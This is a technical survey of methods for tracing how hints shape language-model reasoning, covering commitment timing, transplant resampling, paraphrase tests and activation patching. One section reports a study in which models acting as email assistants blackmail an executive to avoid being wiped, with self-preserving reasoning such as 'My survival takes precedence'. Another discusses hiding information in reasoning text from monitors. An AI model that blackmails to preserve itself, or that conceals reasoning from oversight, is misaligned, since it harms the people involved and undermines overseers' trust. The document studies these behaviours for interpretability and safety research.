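A model's *point of commitment* is the earliest point in its reasoning at which it would already give its final answer if interrupted. Experimenters find it by cutting the reasoning off at several places and making the model answer immediately each time.

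In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 50 school mathematics problems, with and without the right answer as a hint. They cut the model's reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five immediate answers at each cut. The model counted as committed once at least four of the five matched its eventual answer. It answered 40 of the problems correctly both with and without the hint, so these are same-answer cases. In these cases, the median point of commitment was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it.

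This is a large difference between responses with identical final answers, but it doesn't prove that the model used the hint in its uninterrupted reasoning. The hint stays in the prompt when the experimenter cuts the reasoning short, so a model with no time to calculate can copy it, even if it might have worked the problem out when left alone. Shen and colleagues therefore treat early commitment as a reason for closer inspection, not as proof. Experimenters could check this with wrong hints. If interrupted responses repeat a wrong hint that the model rejects when it reasons in full, early commitment shows only that the hint was available to copy.

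Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured commitment step by step in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. From each step of the reasoning, they had the model complete the response 50 times and recorded how often it reached the original answer. They called a step *consequential* if it changed this rate by more than ten percentage points. The questions asked whether the person who wrote a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong. The community had judged that the person was in the wrong, but the hint said that an expert disagreed.

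Across 100 posts, 58% of the responses without the hint contained a consequential step, compared with 15% of those with it. Du and colleagues found the same sharp fall on the 37 posts where the small Qwen model already agreed with the expert. On these posts, the model's reasoning often affected its answer when there was no hint, but with the hint, the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began.

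Some of that effect may be a change in the answer's probability. If a step can move that probability by more than ten points, the answer was not certain beforehand, and another unhinted run might have ended differently. Repeating the whole run and counting answers could therefore also reveal the influence. The mathematics result is different in principle, because a model might reach the right answer every time, with or without the hint, and still commit to it much earlier when given the hint.

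Measuring when a model commits to an answer requires a baseline, because a model often settles on an answer late in its reasoning even without a hint. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined responses from a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 that ended on a planted wrong answer without mentioning its source. When the planted text offered evidence, the probability of the wrong answer reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the text merely stated an answer, the probability reached 50% about 72% of the way through. The study had no matching responses to the same questions without planted text, so it could not establish how much of the later timing was ordinary. The model had switched its answers in these cases, but the same control is needed when the answer stays the same.

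### Why one pair of responses is not enough

If a model rechecks its answer to a puzzle without the hint but not with it, the difference could easily be due to chance. If each unhinted run had a 62.3% chance of containing a recheck, then 47% of the time only one of two unhinted runs of the same puzzle would contain one.

The sample-size formula used earlier for answer probabilities gives about 130 runs per condition to detect a drop from 62.3% to 45.2%. Cornish and Rogers had 146 puzzles with a right hint, which was enough to detect a drop of that size, but correcting for several tests raises the requirement to about 200. The right weak hint lowered rechecking by only 7.5 points, and detecting that would take about 670 runs per condition before any correction. They found no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that the weak hint had no effect.

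Running many puzzles once each also doesn't show how much the note affects any particular puzzle. The average could fall by 17 points because the note made rechecking slightly less likely on every puzzle, or because it nearly always prevented rechecking on a few and had no effect on the rest. To measure the effect on a particular question, an auditor has to run it many times with the hint and many times without, then compare the two sets of responses.

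Measuring commitment requires many more samples, since each cut in each response needs its own set. Five samples can only give proportions in multiples of 20%. Even with 50, a proportion near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points. A long response can also have hundreds of reasoning steps, and some will appear to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts across neighbouring steps rather than testing each step separately.

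The experimenter should also choose the features before looking at the results, because if many are compared, some will differ by chance. Shen and colleagues expected ordinary reasoning to move away from its final answer and back again more often than hinted reasoning. That measure did no better than chance, including on the 40 problems where both answers were right, and they reported this along with the measures that worked.

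## Can resampling or rewording the reasoning trace a hint's influence?

Comparing responses with and without a hint can show that the hint changed the reasoning, but not whether the changed reasoning affected the answer, because the model can also use the hint directly. To separate these two effects, an experimenter can take reasoning the model wrote with the hint and give it to the same model without the hint. Any influence the hint still has on the answer must come through the reasoning text.

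### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues call this *transplant resampling*. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and the hint said that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. For each question, the procedure was:

1. Run the hinted question many times and pick one response that gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
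2. Cut its reasoning after sentence i.
3. Attach the first i sentences to the question without the hint, as if the model had just written them.
4. Sample 100 continuations and record how many end on the hinted answer.
5. Repeat for every i, and plot that rate against i.

If the hint had produced plainly bad arguments, the model would probably reject them once the hint was removed, and the curve would stay low. If the hint acted through a single sentence, the curve would jump at that sentence.

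On the 40 questions Macar and colleagues tested, the curve usually rose gradually, so the bias was subtle and accumulated over many sentences. The word "Wait", which often opens a recheck, also appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. They conclude that the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. In their view, the result is mostly real but biased reasoning, not an argument made up to fit a fixed answer.

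These results do not directly cover cases where the model would have given the same answer without the hint. On each of the 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points, and the transplanted reasoning always ended with that answer.

The design also lacks a control that same-answer cases would need, namely unhinted responses that reached the same wrong answer by chance. Reasoning that ends on an option usually supports that option, so transplanting more of the reasoning should make the option more likely, with or without a hint. Without the control, the rising curve shows that the text leads towards the answer, but not how much of this is due to the hint.

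The gradual pattern may also depend on the kind of model. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2025) tracked how confident models were in their final answer after each reasoning step. Models trained to imitate R1, like the one in the transplant experiment, changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. When a hint changed the answer, the reinforcement-trained models tended to be confident in the hinted option from the start. A transplant experiment on those models might find much less influence in the reasoning text.

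### Separating the direct route from the written one

Zaman and Srivastava also placed hinted reasoning under an unhinted prompt, but they transplanted all of it and read off the probability of the hinted option, h. They define two effects:

- **Direct effect:** P(h | hinted prompt, unhinted reasoning) − P(h | unhinted prompt, unhinted reasoning)
- **Indirect effect:** P(h | unhinted prompt, hinted reasoning) − P(h | unhinted prompt, unhinted reasoning)

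With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the prompt's metadata gave the answer outright, and generally smaller when black squares marked the answer.

Some indirect effect is expected, because the conclusion usually appears near the end of the reasoning, and a model given "so the answer is B" will tend to answer B. Cutting the text earlier, as in transplant resampling, reduces this problem.

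Neither effect is very informative when the hint matches an answer the model was already confident in, because the probability of that answer can barely rise, however much the hint shaped the reasoning. The four combinations of prompt and reasoning are still useful if the experimenter measures something other than the final answer.

### Testing a single sentence

Resampling can also test one sentence at a time. The experimenter goes back to the point just before sentence Sᵢ, lets the model continue many times, and keeps the continuations in which the new sentence means something different. Macar and colleagues define the sentence's *importance* as the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes:

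importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(outcome | Sᵢ replaced by a different sentence) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ kept) ]

The method converts each sentence to a list of numbers and compares the lists. A replacement counts as different in meaning if its similarity to the original is below the median.

This measure can miss an important idea because the model may restate it later. Suppose the experimenter removes the statement that the Mississippians built large mounds. The question still mentions temple-mound builders, so the model may recall the same fact two sentences later and reach the same answer. The removal then appears to have no effect, although the answer may depend on that fact.

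The stricter version therefore uses only continuations in which nothing similar to Sᵢ appears at that point or anywhere later. A related score, *resilience*, counts how hard the idea is to remove:

1. Resample from the sentence and find the closest match to it in the new text.
2. If the match is close enough, add one to the score, move to the matching sentence and resample from there.
3. Stop when no close match appears, or after a set number of rounds.

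A hint could sustain an idea in this way without changing the answer. An experimenter could measure a statement's resilience with and without the hint in the prompt. If the statement keeps coming back only when the hint is there, the hint is helping to produce it.

### A stated reason with little effect

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a fictional scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe it that afternoon. The researchers took 20 responses ending in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

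The reasoning often included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points if half of all responses contained blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on the stricter measure, although the simpler measure had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

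So a model can state a reason that has little effect on its decision. But the experiment removed only the statement. The prompt still said that the executive was about to wipe the model, so self-preservation might influence the decision whether or not the model writes about it. Macar and colleagues don't treat their result as conclusive. Similarly, if deleting "the professor also says A" from the reasoning changes nothing, that sentence was unimportant, but the model may still have used the hint.

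The stricter measure may also exaggerate the importance of plans, because it keeps only continuations in which no similar plan appears later. A response that never plans blackmail is unlikely to contain blackmail, so part of the high score could come from this selection.

### Sentences the model would not have written

Experimenters can add thoughts as well as remove them. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* if not. They edited reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or a pause. For off-policy edits, they wrote the sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

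Off-policy edits had small, unstable effects, while on-policy edits sometimes eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the models did not react to 24% to 28% of off-policy edits, compared with 11% of on-policy ones. A sentence that doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning is easy for a model to ignore or correct.

The sampled sentences may have worked better partly because they were more relevant. A sentence the model writes itself can respond to the specific idea before it, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything. The pattern reversed on mathematics problems, where the model failed to react to 32% of on-policy edits but only 9% of handwritten ones.

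Models are also good at recovering from inserted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They added a faulty step, a false fact or irrelevant text to the models' reasoning and sampled eight continuations each time. In most settings, the models still nearly always reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt became more common right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. So when an inserted error doesn't change the answer, the model may have noticed the error rather than ignored its reasoning.

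### Influence spread over many small steps

A hint can affect the reasoning in many places without any one sentence mattering much. Macar and colleagues found such a pattern in decisions about job candidates. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept the résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They chose eight résumés on which the decisions varied, with an average of 46% in favour of an interview.

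For each résumé and name, they generated 500 responses and resampled once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and estimated how much each group changed the chance of an interview:

effect of a group = average of [P(yes after the sentence) − P(yes before the sentence)]

Even the strongest effects were modest. On one résumé, a remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance by 7.5 percentage points. On another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

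The name changed how often these sentences appeared. The difference in a sentence's frequency between Black women and White men correlated weakly with its effect on the decision (r = 0.25). A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which sentences appeared, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. This regression did not use resampling, so it is weaker causal evidence. For instance, a remark that a candidate is too senior may partly reflect a decision the model was already leaning towards.

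Two candidates can both get an interview even though their names affected which arguments the model was likely to make. Reading the two responses would probably not reveal this, because each argument is plausible and could have appeared under either name. The influence is detectable only across hundreds of responses. The same may be true of a hint that makes the model slightly more likely to mention supporting facts and slightly less likely to raise objections.

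### What it means when damaging the reasoning changes nothing

Researchers were editing chains of thought well before these resampling methods. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four tests on a 175-billion-parameter model:

- **Truncation:** cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer.
- **Added mistakes:** put an error into one sentence and let the model continue.
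- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with rows of dots.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the beginning and let the model continue.

Results varied widely between tasks. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy rose from 28% without reasoning to 43% with it. On easy school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and accuracy was 96% either way. Replacing the reasoning with dots was no better than answering immediately, so the benefit on the harder tasks did not come just from having more text to process.

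When a model can give the same answer without reasoning, an unchanged answer after the reasoning is deleted doesn't show that the model ignored the reasoning. Deleting a document fails as a test for the same reason. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to check the model's actual process.

A model may follow its reasoning even when it could answer correctly without it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of a model on arithmetic, one from partway through its later training and one from the end. Without reasoning, they got 99% and 98% of the problems right, so deleting correct reasoning would have made almost no difference to their accuracy. But when given reasoning that led to a wrong answer on ten problems both could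 solve without reasoning, the earlier version gave the wrong answer on all ten and the later one on seven.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains more precisely what deletion measures. Its *load-bearing gap* is a model's accuracy with its own reasoning minus its accuracy after an experimenter replaces that reasoning. If the replacement does not depend on what the original reasoning said, accuracy falls to the level the model could reach without its reasoning. The gap is large on tasks that need many steps in sequence, but close to zero on questions the model can answer immediately, whether or not it normally uses its reasoning to answer them.

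The difficulty of the question therefore matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one intermediate step and made the model continue from there. As tasks became harder for the model, the written reasoning went from having little effect on the answer to determining it. A null result on an easy question is thus weak evidence about whether a hint's influence passes through the text on a hard one.

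Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the confidence of one model, QwQ-32B, shifted noticeably during its reasoning even when its answer did not change, so measuring confidence can reveal some activity that isn't visible from the answer alone. They also point out that a model may consider alternatives before confirming its first choice, so an unchanged answer does not show that the reasoning was only a justification. Even steady confidence would not prove that it was, since the text could accurately describe a process that was already complete.

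### Finding where the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located where a model commits to an answer by cutting off its reasoning after each sentence and finding the largest rise in confidence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The answer usually settled well before the reasoning ended, although the model often went on to question or recheck it.

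They then changed a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning on difficult mathematics problems. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed numbers up to the point of commitment, and 95% of the time when they changed numbers after it. Much of the later rechecking therefore seems to have had little effect on the answer. If a hint suppresses rechecking, the missing rechecks may also have had little effect.

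The sudden jump and the gradual curves from transplant resampling come from methods that measure different things, so they need not conflict. Scalena and colleagues measured what the model would answer if interrupted, while Macar and colleagues measured where its reasoning would eventually lead. A sentence can make the model more likely to reach an answer eventually without making it give that answer if interrupted at that point. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

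Scalena and colleagues left out every response where the model already answered correctly without reasoning. This makes sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but it excludes many same-answer cases, where the answer is settled before the first sentence of reasoning, with or without the hint. In those cases, the experimenter needs to ask both when the answer is settled and how firmly.

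### Rewording the reasoning

If a hint's influence passes through the reasoning text, it could lie in the argument or the wording. Paraphrasing is meant to change only the wording. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy with paraphrased reasoning closely matched accuracy with the original on almost all tasks. They paraphrased only the beginning of the reasoning because the end usually states the answer, which a model would simply copy.

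Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, used paraphrasing to test whether a model hides information in its wording, for example by using a numbered list for one purpose and bullet points for another. Roger had another model reword 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained Claude's base model, which had not yet learned to reason in this way, on either the original or the reworded text. Accuracy on mathematics problems was very similar in both cases, so hidden information in the wording probably played little part.

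That conclusion depends on the paraphrase removing any hidden information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that similar accuracy could mean either that there was no hidden information or that it survived the rewording. Anthropic has used the same method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem also affects current safety tests. Roger estimates that the paraphrases broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and meaning. If so, hidden information could account for at most about seven percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than fifty added by reasoning.

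Newer results suggest that the wording of reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it hides no information. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning so far and let the model continue, accuracy fell more consistently than after any of their other edits, although it generally remained high. The paraphrases had removed some expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter reasoning. The earlier tests may have missed this effect because their reasoning averaged only four sentences and probably contained little doubt to remove.

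Rewording and confirming hints can both reduce doubt, so rewording *unhinted* reasoning may make it look and behave more like hinted reasoning. An experimenter should therefore reword both kinds and compare how the model continues from each. If the continuations differ before rewording but not after, the difference probably came from wording such as "Wait". If they still differ after rewording, the difference more likely comes from the arguments.

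### A transplant test for same-answer cases

Nobody seems to have run a transplant experiment designed for hints that agree with the model, but the existing methods suggest how to do it. The following is a proposal. Take the temple-mound question, where the model nearly always answers A and the professor also favours A. Collect 50 hinted and 50 unhinted responses that answer A, leaving out any that mention the professor. Keep the first five sentences of each, and continue them both from the prompt with the hint and from the prompt without it. Then record three things:

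- **How settled the answer is:** how often the model says A if made to answer immediately.
- **Alternatives:** how often the continuations discuss another option.
- **Resistance to challenge:** how often the continuations still end on A after the experimenter inserts a sentence of doubt.

The numbers below are invented to show how the results would work. In all four rows, the model's final answer is A at least 98% of the time when it is not challenged.

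| Prompt | First five sentences from | Immediate answer is A | Another option discussed | Still A after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Unhinted response | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| No hint | Hinted response | 90% | 45% | 78% |
| Hint | Unhinted response | 96% | 40% | 85% |
| Hint | Hinted response | 98% | 30% | 91% |

The top two rows differ only in the transplanted text. The text from hinted responses raises resistance to the challenge by 8 points, so the hint influenced the reasoning in a way that makes the answer harder to overturn. The first and third rows differ by 15 points, which is the hint's direct effect. Together the two effects add 21 points, less than their sum of 23, which shows that they overlap slightly.

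The figures for immediate answers are harder to interpret in the bottom two rows, because an interrupted model could be copying the hint, as it could in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Copying can't explain the difference between the top two rows, because neither prompt contains the hint.

The challenge should be a sentence of doubt that the model itself sometimes writes at that point, since it may ignore a handwritten one. It also has to be strong enough to overturn some unhinted answers. If the model rejects every challenge, resistance will be near 100% in all four rows and the test will be uninformative. The experimenter should use the same challenges in every row. The unhinted prompt should include a neutral remark about the professor, both when collecting responses and when continuing them.

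Continuations from one response share the same opening, so 100 continuations from each of 50 responses are not 5,000 independent results. Collecting more responses would usually help more than adding continuations. Leaving out responses that mention the professor could bias the comparison, because the hint may have affected those responses differently.

The transplant test could also be tried on a model whose behaviour is known. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way to make such a model. The researchers gave a model the correct answer and asked it to write plausible reasoning before repeating that answer, which produced examples of reasoning written to fit a given conclusion. If the test could not distinguish those examples from ordinary reasoning that reached the same answer, a null result on the professor's hint would be weak evidence that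 the hint had no influence.

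## What can activation patching find that removing text cannot?

The tests so far mainly edit text, either in the prompt or in the model's reasoning. These edits cannot switch off the model's memory or show which route through the layers brought "Paris" to the output. In *activation patching*, the experimenter instead copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

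As Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a simple version goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
4. Record how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
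5. Repeat for other activations.

Patching can only detect what differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt shows where the model handles the landmark, while an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where it handles the language. The copied state can be as small as one neuron's activation or as large as the stored attention states for a whole passage.

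Experimenters often put the result on a common scale:

normalised effect = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Here *original* is the output on the prompt under study, and *altered* is the output on the changed prompt. *Patched* is the output on the changed prompt after the experimenter copies in a state from the original run. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and 1 means it fully restored the original output.

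Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the *logit difference* most as a measure of the output. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose a document names the capital of an invented country. That capital's logit is 6 higher than its nearest rival's when the model has the document, and 2 lower when it doesn't. If a patch raises the difference from −2 to 4, its normalised effect is (4 + 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

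When the question is about France, the model answers "Paris" whether the document is about France or Canada. Suppose "Paris" leads "Tokyo" by 8.0 in the first run and 7.9 in the second. The score divides a patch's effect by the difference between the runs, which is only 0.1. A patch that raises the lead by 0.15 therefore scores 1.5, and one that lowers it by 0.2 scores −2, so tiny changes look like large effects.

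This problem doesn't affect every same-answer case. In the earlier example, where the memory and the document each add 4 to the log-odds of "Paris", the two runs give the same answer but their log-odds still differ by 4, which is large enough for the formula to work. The formula fails when the document's contribution levels off or blocks recall, because both runs then have nearly the same score.

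### Three ways round the missing difference

The experimenter can also run the model on the true document but replace the states at the word "Paris" with those at "Tokyo" from a run whose document says "Tokyo". The two unpatched runs now give different answers, so the denominator is large. If the patched run answers "Tokyo", those states can carry an answer from the document to the output. Rewriting the document would show that too, but patching one layer or component at a time also shows where the information travels.

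As with a false document, though, the conflict with memory may change how much the model relies on that route.

A second option is to disrupt recall and then restore the context. The experimenter starts from a run with the irrelevant document and recall switched off, so the model no longer answers "Paris". The experimenter then copies in the states from the document about France to test whether the context alone can bring the answer back. This is close to the test in the original Halpern–Pearl definition.

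Disrupting recall cleanly is difficult. An early method added random noise to the numbers that represent the words of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers have not used it much recently, partly because the model can still find the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. Adding noise to the word "France" in the question would also hide which country the question is about, so the model could not look up the capital in the document either. Switching off the components that recall capitals would be better, if the experimenter knows which ones they are.

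The experimenter must also choose carefully which states to restore, because a late state contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one neuron that combines both words. Restoring that neuron restores the answer, even though the neuron depends on several earlier steps. A late state from an ordinary "Paris" run may contain a "Paris" that came from memory, so the restored states should come from a run in which recall was also off.

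If the answer returns, the context route can produce it alone. But the model may use that route only when recall fails, so this result, like that of the "Tokyo" patch, shows that the route can carry the answer, not that it did when both sources agreed.

The third option is to measure an intermediate state instead of the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several such measures, including how much one component attends to a particular word. When the answer is "Paris", the experimenter could measure how strongly the model reads from the answer in the document, or how strongly its recall components favour "Paris". These measurements can differ a lot between two runs that give the same answer. Weaker recall with the true document than with the irrelevant one would suggest preemption, while strong reading from the document alongside full recall would fit overdetermination.

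This is the only one of the three methods that examines the model while the document and the model's recall support the same answer. Its weakness is that a step can occur without affecting the answer, just as the sergeant's order has no effect when the soldiers obey the major's identical one. To check whether a step affected the answer, the experimenter can apply Halpern's modified test, which here means deleting the document while holding the recall components at their values from the original run.

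### AND, OR and ADDER

Patching works in two directions. *Noising* copies states from the altered prompt into the original run and looks for what breaks the answer. *Denoising* copies states from the original prompt into the altered run and looks for what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not mirror images, and show why with two small circuits. (A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour.)

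| Circuit | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the output needs both inputs | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| OR: either input is enough | No effect | Restores the answer |

Patching a single input doesn't change the output when you noise one input of an OR circuit, because the other is still intact, or when you denoise one input of an AND circuit, because the other is still missing.

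Denoising therefore seems suited to cases where the document and the model's memory are each enough to produce the answer, but only if it starts from a run that lacks both. Swapping in an irrelevant document removes only the document, so the model can still answer from memory and denoising has nothing to restore. The experiment also has to disrupt recall, as in the second workaround.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third kind of connection, the *ADDER gate*, in which each input contributes separately to a total. The paper proves that both noising and denoising recover complete ADDER gates, since noising one input lowers the total and denoising one raises it. It also proves that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that the reverse holds for denoising. Most methods for finding circuits use noising,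 so they tend to miss redundancy.

A greedy search can find part of an OR gate. It tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any that seem not to matter. It removes the first of two redundant inputs because the second is still there, then keeps the second because it has become essential. Only the order of the search determines which input stays in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising patching and comparing the results. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using three tasks: working out who received a drink, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and choosing between words such as "herself" and "themselves".

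The results on the first task roughly matched what the labels predicted. Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, but removing a second ADDER connection added considerably more damage.

They then compared circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined method's circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone, so fewer working alternatives remained in the rest of the model. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the first task, with 1,000 connections and greedy search, noising-only circuits differed from each other by an average of about 22 more connections than combined circuits did. The gap was about 90 with a method that learns which connections to keep.

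When run in isolation, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output only about as well as the noising-only ones, and Chen and colleagues accept that their contribution is largely theoretical. The comparison also misclassifies some ADDER connections as AND or OR if one search returns many more connections than the other.

Their findings about the gates are still useful for same-answer cases. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always performed the same function, which fits the idea of interchangeable backups. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which supports Mueller's view that effects inside a model are often additive. But in none of the three tasks could the model get the same answer from both a document and memory, so it is still unknown which kind of gate joins those two sources.

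### A cheaper estimate with a blind spot

Exact patching needs a separate run for every state the experimenter tests, and a large model has far too many states for that. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a state changes very slightly. For noising, the estimate is

effect ≈ (altered state − original state) · gradient of the output in the original run

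The experimenter runs the model once on each prompt to obtain the states, and does one backward pass, the calculation used in training to compute gradients. The amount of computation therefore hardly depends on the number of states.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate over the whole distance between the two states. Chen and colleagues built a toy OR gate that shows what happens when it does not. With x standing for the number of active inputs, its output is

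output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output is 1 when x is 1 or 2, and 0 when x is 0. In the original run x is 2, where the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and both inputs score zero. A greedy search would keep one of them, because it measures the second input after removing the first. Attribution patching measures each input with all the others in place, so it finds neither. Starting from the altered run, where x is 0, would reveal both inputs, but it would miss AND gates.

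Attribution patching also underestimates influence when the output levels off gradually. In the example where the memory and the document each add 4 to the log-odds, deleting the document lowers the probability of "Paris" by 1.8 percentage points. Attribution patching would predict a fall of only 0.13 points, because the gradient of the probability is so small there. In log-odds, the estimate would be exactly right, because the contributions add. An experimenter who uses attribution patching in same-answer cases should therefore avoid probabilities, but changing the units can't help when the two sources form a true OR gate inside the model.

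### When other components make up for the loss

Self-repair, in which other components make up for a disabled one, adds to the problem of redundancy.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for a disrupted one in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual-recall prompts. They replaced the output of one *attention layer*, which moves information between tokens, with its output on unrelated prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more as a result. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

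Compensation by other components can make a component that the model used look unimportant. Suppose the route from the document adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". When the experimenter disables it, other components restore 2.8, so the measured effect is only 1.2. If the experimenter keeps only components with effects above 1.5, the results omit the route, although it supplied all 4 in the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about this because the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see. That is reasonable for a strong component, but less so for one close to the cutoff.

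In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied *attention heads*, the smaller parts that make up each attention layer. They tested several model families on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Self-repair was common in later layers, but its size varied widely. The model could make up for almost all of the loss of a head on one word and hardly any of the loss of the same head on another, and sometimes it did better without the head.

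They traced possibly 30% of self-repair to a step that rescales the model's combined state before the output. Disabling a head tends to shrink that state, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the rescaling, not a backup component taking over. The rest was so noisy that they doubted it had a single explanation.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary". Disabling all three lowered Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

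Gong and colleagues then disabled the three main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the ordinary run. The lead fell by a further 0.57. This applies Halpern's modified test inside a real model, and it shows that the original effect was small partly because the backups responded.

They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if the experimenter examines only the intact model. Their method therefore measures how much each component matters before and after disabling the main heads, and ranks components by the increase. It separated backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.650 for attribution patching in the intact model. A refined version of attribution patching reached 0.938 when applied in both conditions, so the lower score came mainly from examining only the intact model, not from using gradients.

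The method requires the experimenter to name the main components in advance, and it worked less well where nobody had already mapped the backups. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea that backups wake up at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and located the one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they varied its strength λ from +1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

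contribution = baseline + γλ

A component with a negative γ opposes the signal in the normal run, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a *counterweight*. What looks like repair is then a reduction in opposition that was already there. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

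Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change they examined, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because their intervention reverses a signal instead of deleting it, and reversing a signal need not shrink the model's combined state. The study covers one task and one output token, and they chose components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

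*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both accounts are partly right. As the experimenters disabled ten retrieval heads one by one in the small Pythia-410M model, the backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. The backup heads did not respond the same way when the experimenters cut only the direct link from the retrieval heads to them, so their response must have depended on some other change in the model.

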